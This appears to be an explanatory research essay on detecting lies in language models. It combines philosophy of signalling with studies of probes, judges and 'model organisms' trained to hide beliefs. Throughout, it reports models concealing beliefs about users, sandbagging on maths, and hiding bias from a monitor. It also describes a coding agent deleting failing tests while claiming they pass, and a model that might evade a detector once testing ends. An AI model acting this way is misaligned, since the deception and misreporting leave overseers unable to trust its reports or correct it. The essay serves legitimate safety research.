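Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea that deception is misleading someone for one's own benefit, but they argue that Skyrms's test for misleading signals is too broad. In one example, females of an imaginary species are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability. Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, which in effect means "I am terrestrial or amphibious". When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from ⅓ to ½, and the male chooses a mating place that suits her better than it suits him. Skyrms's definition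 counts this as deception, although the signal is true and raises the probability that she is amphibious from ⅓ to ½ as well. The unsafe system's signal is a clearer case because it makes the truth seem less likely.

Skyrms's definition also excludes white lies, because they don't harm the receiver. Birch (2019) instead defines deception as a sender strategically exploiting a receiver by bringing about a response that would benefit the receiver in a different type of situation. For example, deploying a system is a good response when the system is safe, and an unsafe system that signals "safe" exploits that response.

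### When there is no false assertion to find

Skyrms's definition doesn't specify what a system asserts when it sends the signal. Suppose the signal's meaning is just the probability it gives the developer, so that "safe" means "given this signal, I am safe with probability 0.889". That is true whenever a system sends the signal, because eight out of nine systems that send it are safe. Even an unsafe system that sends it would assert nothing false, so a detector would have no lie to find.

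The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the same puzzle with a child learning the word "dog". If an adult saying "dog" points to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time, the word might mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree". It might also mean "dog", with the adult wrong or lying a fifth of the time, and the frequencies would be the same.

The problem is worse if every unsafe system signals "safe". The signal then leaves the probability of safety at 0.8, so by Skyrms's test it isn't misleading and none of the unsafe systems is deceptive.

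Animal mimicry raises a similar difficulty. In the essay's version of the firefly story, a male approaching a new area expects a mate with probability ⅓, a predator with probability ⅙, and otherwise nothing. If mates and predators always flash the same signal and males have adapted to this, the signal raises the probability of a mate to ⅔ and of a predator to ⅓. So when a predator sends the signal, the male's probability that a predator is present, which is the truth, doubles. Fallis and Lewis at first concluded that such a signal is not deceptive. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they proposed a new account of what signals mean to explain how the predator misleads the male.

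Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, also distinguish a signal's meaning from the information it carries. They propose that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which the sender and receiver have the same interests. "Wolf" would still mean wolf if false alarms became more common than real ones, because its meaning comes from people trying to warn one another.

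To apply this to the safety signal, suppose that half of the unsafe systems share the developer's goal of keeping unsafe systems out of use, while the other half want to be deployed anyway. Among the systems that share the developer's goals, the safe ones signal "safe" and the unsafe ones stay silent, so the signal means "I am safe". The other unsafe systems say something false when they send it.

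This is a good solution where such situations exist, but Skyrms and Barrett accept that their account doesn't apply where they don't. It applies to English sentences, because people have used "safe" cooperatively for centuries. It is harder to apply to activations. Training adjusts all the layers of a network toward the same goal, so it doesn't reward earlier layers for misleading later ones, and the activations they pass on could have meanings of this kind. That would change if developers trained a model to avoid setting off a lie detector, because its activations would then also be signals to the detector, from a sender with opposing interests.

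### What each account of content asks of a detector

Suppose a user asks a model whether it is being tested. The model answers "No" although its test-marking state is strong, and a detector that compares the answer with the state flags a lie. Whether this flag is evidence of a lie depends on what gives the state its content.

On a truth-conditional account, the answer is a lie only if it contradicts the state. English gives the answer its truth condition. But if the state means only "this text has benchmark formatting", a model could be in that state and honestly answer "No". A truth-conditional theory can describe the contradiction, but we need another theory to show that it exists.

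Use-based accounts require the model to rely on the state's content in something other than its denial. For example, the state might lead the model to look for a grading script while it denies that there is a test. If the state's only effect is to make the model print "No", the detector may have found just a habit of denial. On Brandom's version, the model must also be able to undertake commitments. Otherwise its "No" is not an assertion and so can't be a lie.

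For a teleosemantic theorist, function depends on training history. If training strengthened the detector's direction because it helped the model follow instructions to play a part, the direction is working properly when it is active during harmless fiction. Training history can also be evidence that a model deceives without intending to. Suppose raters rewarded a model's denials because the denials made them believe something false. Causing false beliefs would then be part of the denials' function, much as it is for the predatory firefly's signal.

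A radical interpreter would treat the detector's report as one piece of evidence among many. The report supports an accusation of lying if the best explanation of the model's behaviour includes a belief that it is being tested. It supports an accusation of strategic deception only if that explanation also includes a reason for hiding the belief. If the model treats the customers as real in every other way, a strong activation is not enough to support either accusation.

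### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that we lack such examples for strategic deception, because most of the apparent cases also fit other explanations.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, has given its owner a false belief. But it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Smith and colleagues find the same uncertainty in a model trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to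 describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalize. It may have planned to hide its bias, or just acquired a habit of criticizing some applicants.

A model may also be playing a role. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the US president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but added stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse. It seems to have been writing fiction, and writing a character's lies isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. This isn't conclusive, because the question itself may lead the model to identify the prompt as artificial.

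Sometimes the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it strong evidence against this or used prompts resembling jailbreaks, which are designed to override a model's training. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini believed what Smith and colleagues told it, then "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie. Researchers who label a statement a lie because the model contradicts it in another conversation would then wrongly label this mistake a lie.

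### Beliefs, desires and actions

All three problems depend on what the model believes. Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance, so they attribute whatever beliefs best predict a model's behaviour. We can often work out an agent's beliefs from its desires and actions. We know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, so we can learn what they believe by watching them. But we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires.

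It is harder to tell what a chatbot believes from conversation alone, because nearly everything it does is make statements. If it contradicts itself, we may have no other action to show which statement it believed. Agents provide better evidence because they do more than make statements. If a coding agent deletes the tests that failed and then tells its user that all the tests pass, the deletion conflicts with the impression it gives.

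One way researchers have tried to avoid these problems is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever it intends by them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. A detector like this would miss Mary's true but misleading answer, but Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and checking the answers. A direct question would force Mary to either confess or lie. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether lines in a role-play count as false.

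Another approach is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But a model that deceives without writing down its plan will count as honest. A detector that performs well on these labels may recognize only deception that the model puts into words.

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief by training it on documents that treat a false claim as true. This sometimes works, but less reliably when the claim is implausible. To find out whether it worked, they need the same evidence they would need for any other model.

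Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying deception that arises naturally when agents carry out complex tasks, although such cases have many possible explanations. Detectors developed on simple cases might also work on strategic deception. But researchers can't check this without clear examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want evidence that a detector works before halting a deployment because of it.

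Even with perfect labels, a probe can generalize only if different lies have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may have no internal state for that attack, because each instance results from a separate search for good moves. Similarly, a model might deceive people repeatedly without any single state that marks deception. An interpretationist could still call the model deceptive, but a probe would have no consistent state to detect.

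### Thirty-one models that researchers told to lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the most detailed test of these methods in this section. It compared four detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. It counted a false statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false at the time, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

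In their first set of tests, the researchers used trivia questions and 128 system prompts, half encouraging honesty and half encouraging lying. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took this as evidence that it knew the answer. They accept that some prompts may have changed a model's beliefs instead of making it lie, so they mainly use these tests to compare detectors.

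The four detectors use different evidence:

- The Apollo probe, a method from the safety organization Apollo Research, reads activations while the model gives its answer. It learns from true and false facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie. It uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", known as logprobs when written as logarithms.
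- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning but not the system prompt.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The median across the models was 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.81 for the unrelated-questions classifier.

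All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge's results also depended on whether a model reasoned in writing. It scored 0.98 on several recent reasoning models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models that do not normally write out their reasoning.

### Thirteen models that researchers trained to lie

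A deceptive model would probably not have a system prompt telling it to lie, so Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some assumed that every user was a woman, or that every user was a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, invented academic citations or subtly promoted themselves.

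To make each one, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret behaviour and collected the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model lightly edited the responses, and the researchers then trained the Qwen model on them without the system prompt.

In one example, a user asked a model to translate some sentences about a trip to a bakery into French. The model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, the model again wrote in its reasoning that they were female, but answered that it had no information about their gender.

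The researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning clearly showed the secret belief. The models had learned from examples of such reasoning and might have been repeating it, so the researchers also tested them on questions unlike those in the training data. The gender models acted on the intended assumption in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

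These results are good evidence for belief\* in Schwitzgebel's sense, since the models used the information in varied situations. They are weaker evidence for belief in a fuller sense, because nothing the user wrote gave the model a reason to think the user was female. The training method also copied responses to a system prompt, so the models may have learned to play the role the prompt described.

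The detectors that used activations or logprobs did much worse on these models. The table gives the median balanced accuracy and a ranking score, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies | Ranking score on prompted lies | Ranking score on trained lies |
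|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The ranking scores show that the probes still carried some information. The Apollo probe tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold separated them poorly. The researchers had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

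Training may not explain all of the fall. Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts for the gender secret, without further training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did no better than chance there either, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly even when a prompt causes it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the prompts, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training.

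The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, far better than the other detectors. But the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. Its score shows that a judge can recognize lies when a model writes down what it is hiding. It doesn't measure how well the judge would do on a model that left its plans out of its reasoning.

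### Errors in earlier tests

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how Apollo Research had evaluated its probe. In 2025, Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. But the released code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, when it should have used each response's average score. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses on a role-playing test.

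Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests that includes both prompted and trained lying, found that detectors' balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings. But some of its labels are doubtful. One part uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. If a model answers correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie.

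This method relies on the answer key. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the original questions, and it flagged about 30% of them as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing correct answer. In the Liars' Bench responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model's results conflicted with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. The checking model makes mistakes too, and the researchers don't know how much these labels affected the published scores. But a detector that correctly classified an answer as honest would be marked wrong if the answer key had mislabelled that answer as a lie.

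Many earlier model organisms may not have been lying either. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of them and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. Several were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is bad at describing itself. Even without special training, it answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about the four secret behaviours that the researchers used in some of their own models, it falsely said it had them in 17.5–20% of cases, compared with 0–2.5% for the two Qwen models. A false answer is weak evidence of a lie if the model's answers about itself are unreliable.

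### The circularity of verifying beliefs

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements that they know to be lies, so they need to know that the model believes otherwise. But finding out what a model believes when it says the opposite is already a kind of lie detection. Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues point out this circularity. Denamganaï raises a related problem for descriptions of activations, since labelling a description as true or false assumes that we already have some way of knowing what the model knows.

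Testing a lie detector only on lies that researchers can verify is like testing a forgery detector only on paintings that experts have already exposed as fakes. The test can show that the detector's results match the experts' judgments, but not that it would catch a forgery good enough to fool them. Similarly, lies that researchers can verify may be easier to detect than the ones that worry them most.

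The circularity is less serious if the evidence for the belief differs from the evidence the detector uses. The French translation shows the gender model's assumption without the model having to state it, so researchers can verify the belief from translations and then test a probe on the model's denials. This is better than verifying beliefs from written reasoning and then testing a judge that reads the same reasoning. But the two kinds of evidence may still not be fully independent. Cooney and colleagues suggest that making a belief detectable by one method may also make it easier to detect by others.

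How hard it is to detect a lie depends partly on the theory of belief. Interpretationists hold that a belief must make a difference to behaviour in some possible situation, so every lie is detectable in principle, but researchers can test only a few situations. On a teleosemantic theory, a model's training history is also evidence, and the researchers who trained the model know what they rewarded. But knowing that they rewarded a denial does not tell them whether the model learned to conceal a belief or just to say "No".

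### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for these methods. The weak hope is that a lie detector will be one useful tool among many. It could help even if it detected general misbehaviour rather than lies, because auditors could investigate whatever it flagged. Many of the flags would be false alarms, though. If one response in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses, only about 7% of the responses it flags will be lies.

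The weak hope requires little philosophy, because it needs only a correlation between the detector's score and bad behaviour. Such a correlation is also the only help available when a model has harmful goals without knowing it, since the model could sincerely deny having them and a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial.

The strong hope is that a detector will justify confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at most a 5% chance that the model believes it has a certain harmful goal. This requires the detector to respond to a state with the right content and the model to hold that content as a belief.

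The earlier example shows how accurate such a detector would have to be. After the system signals "safe", the developer's credence in its safety is 0.889. Suppose the developer also uses a lie detector that falsely flags 1% of honest signals, and that every unsafe system knows it is unsafe. If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies and raises no alarm, the probability that the system is safe becomes

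$$\frac{0.889 \times 0.99}{0.889 \times 0.99 + 0.111 \times (1 - t)}.$$

| Lies the detector catches | Probability of safety if it raises no alarm |
|---|---|
| 96% | 99.5% |
| 73.2% | 96.7% |
| 31% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 89.3% |

On the trained models, the Did-You-Lie and Apollo probes had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.52. With a false alarm rate of 1%, those scores correspond to catching 31% and 5% of lies. A detector that caught only 5% would hardly change the developer's mind. The 73.2% rate would be enough for 95% confidence in this example, but it comes from prompted role-play, and the developer would have no good reason to expect it to hold for a system that had learned to lie in training.

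Cooney and colleagues conclude that today's detectors fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope may still be realistic. Their results support both conclusions. The results may overstate how well the detectors would work on a dangerous model, because nobody had trained the tested models to evade the detectors.

A model that recognized when a lie detector was being tested could also make its lies easy to catch during the test and hide them better afterwards. The test would then overstate the detector's accuracy in ordinary use. Researchers could look for this by suppressing the internal state thought to mark a test and checking whether the model's lies become harder to detect. Finding no change would be reassuring only if they knew that the state represented being tested rather than the formatting of the test prompts.
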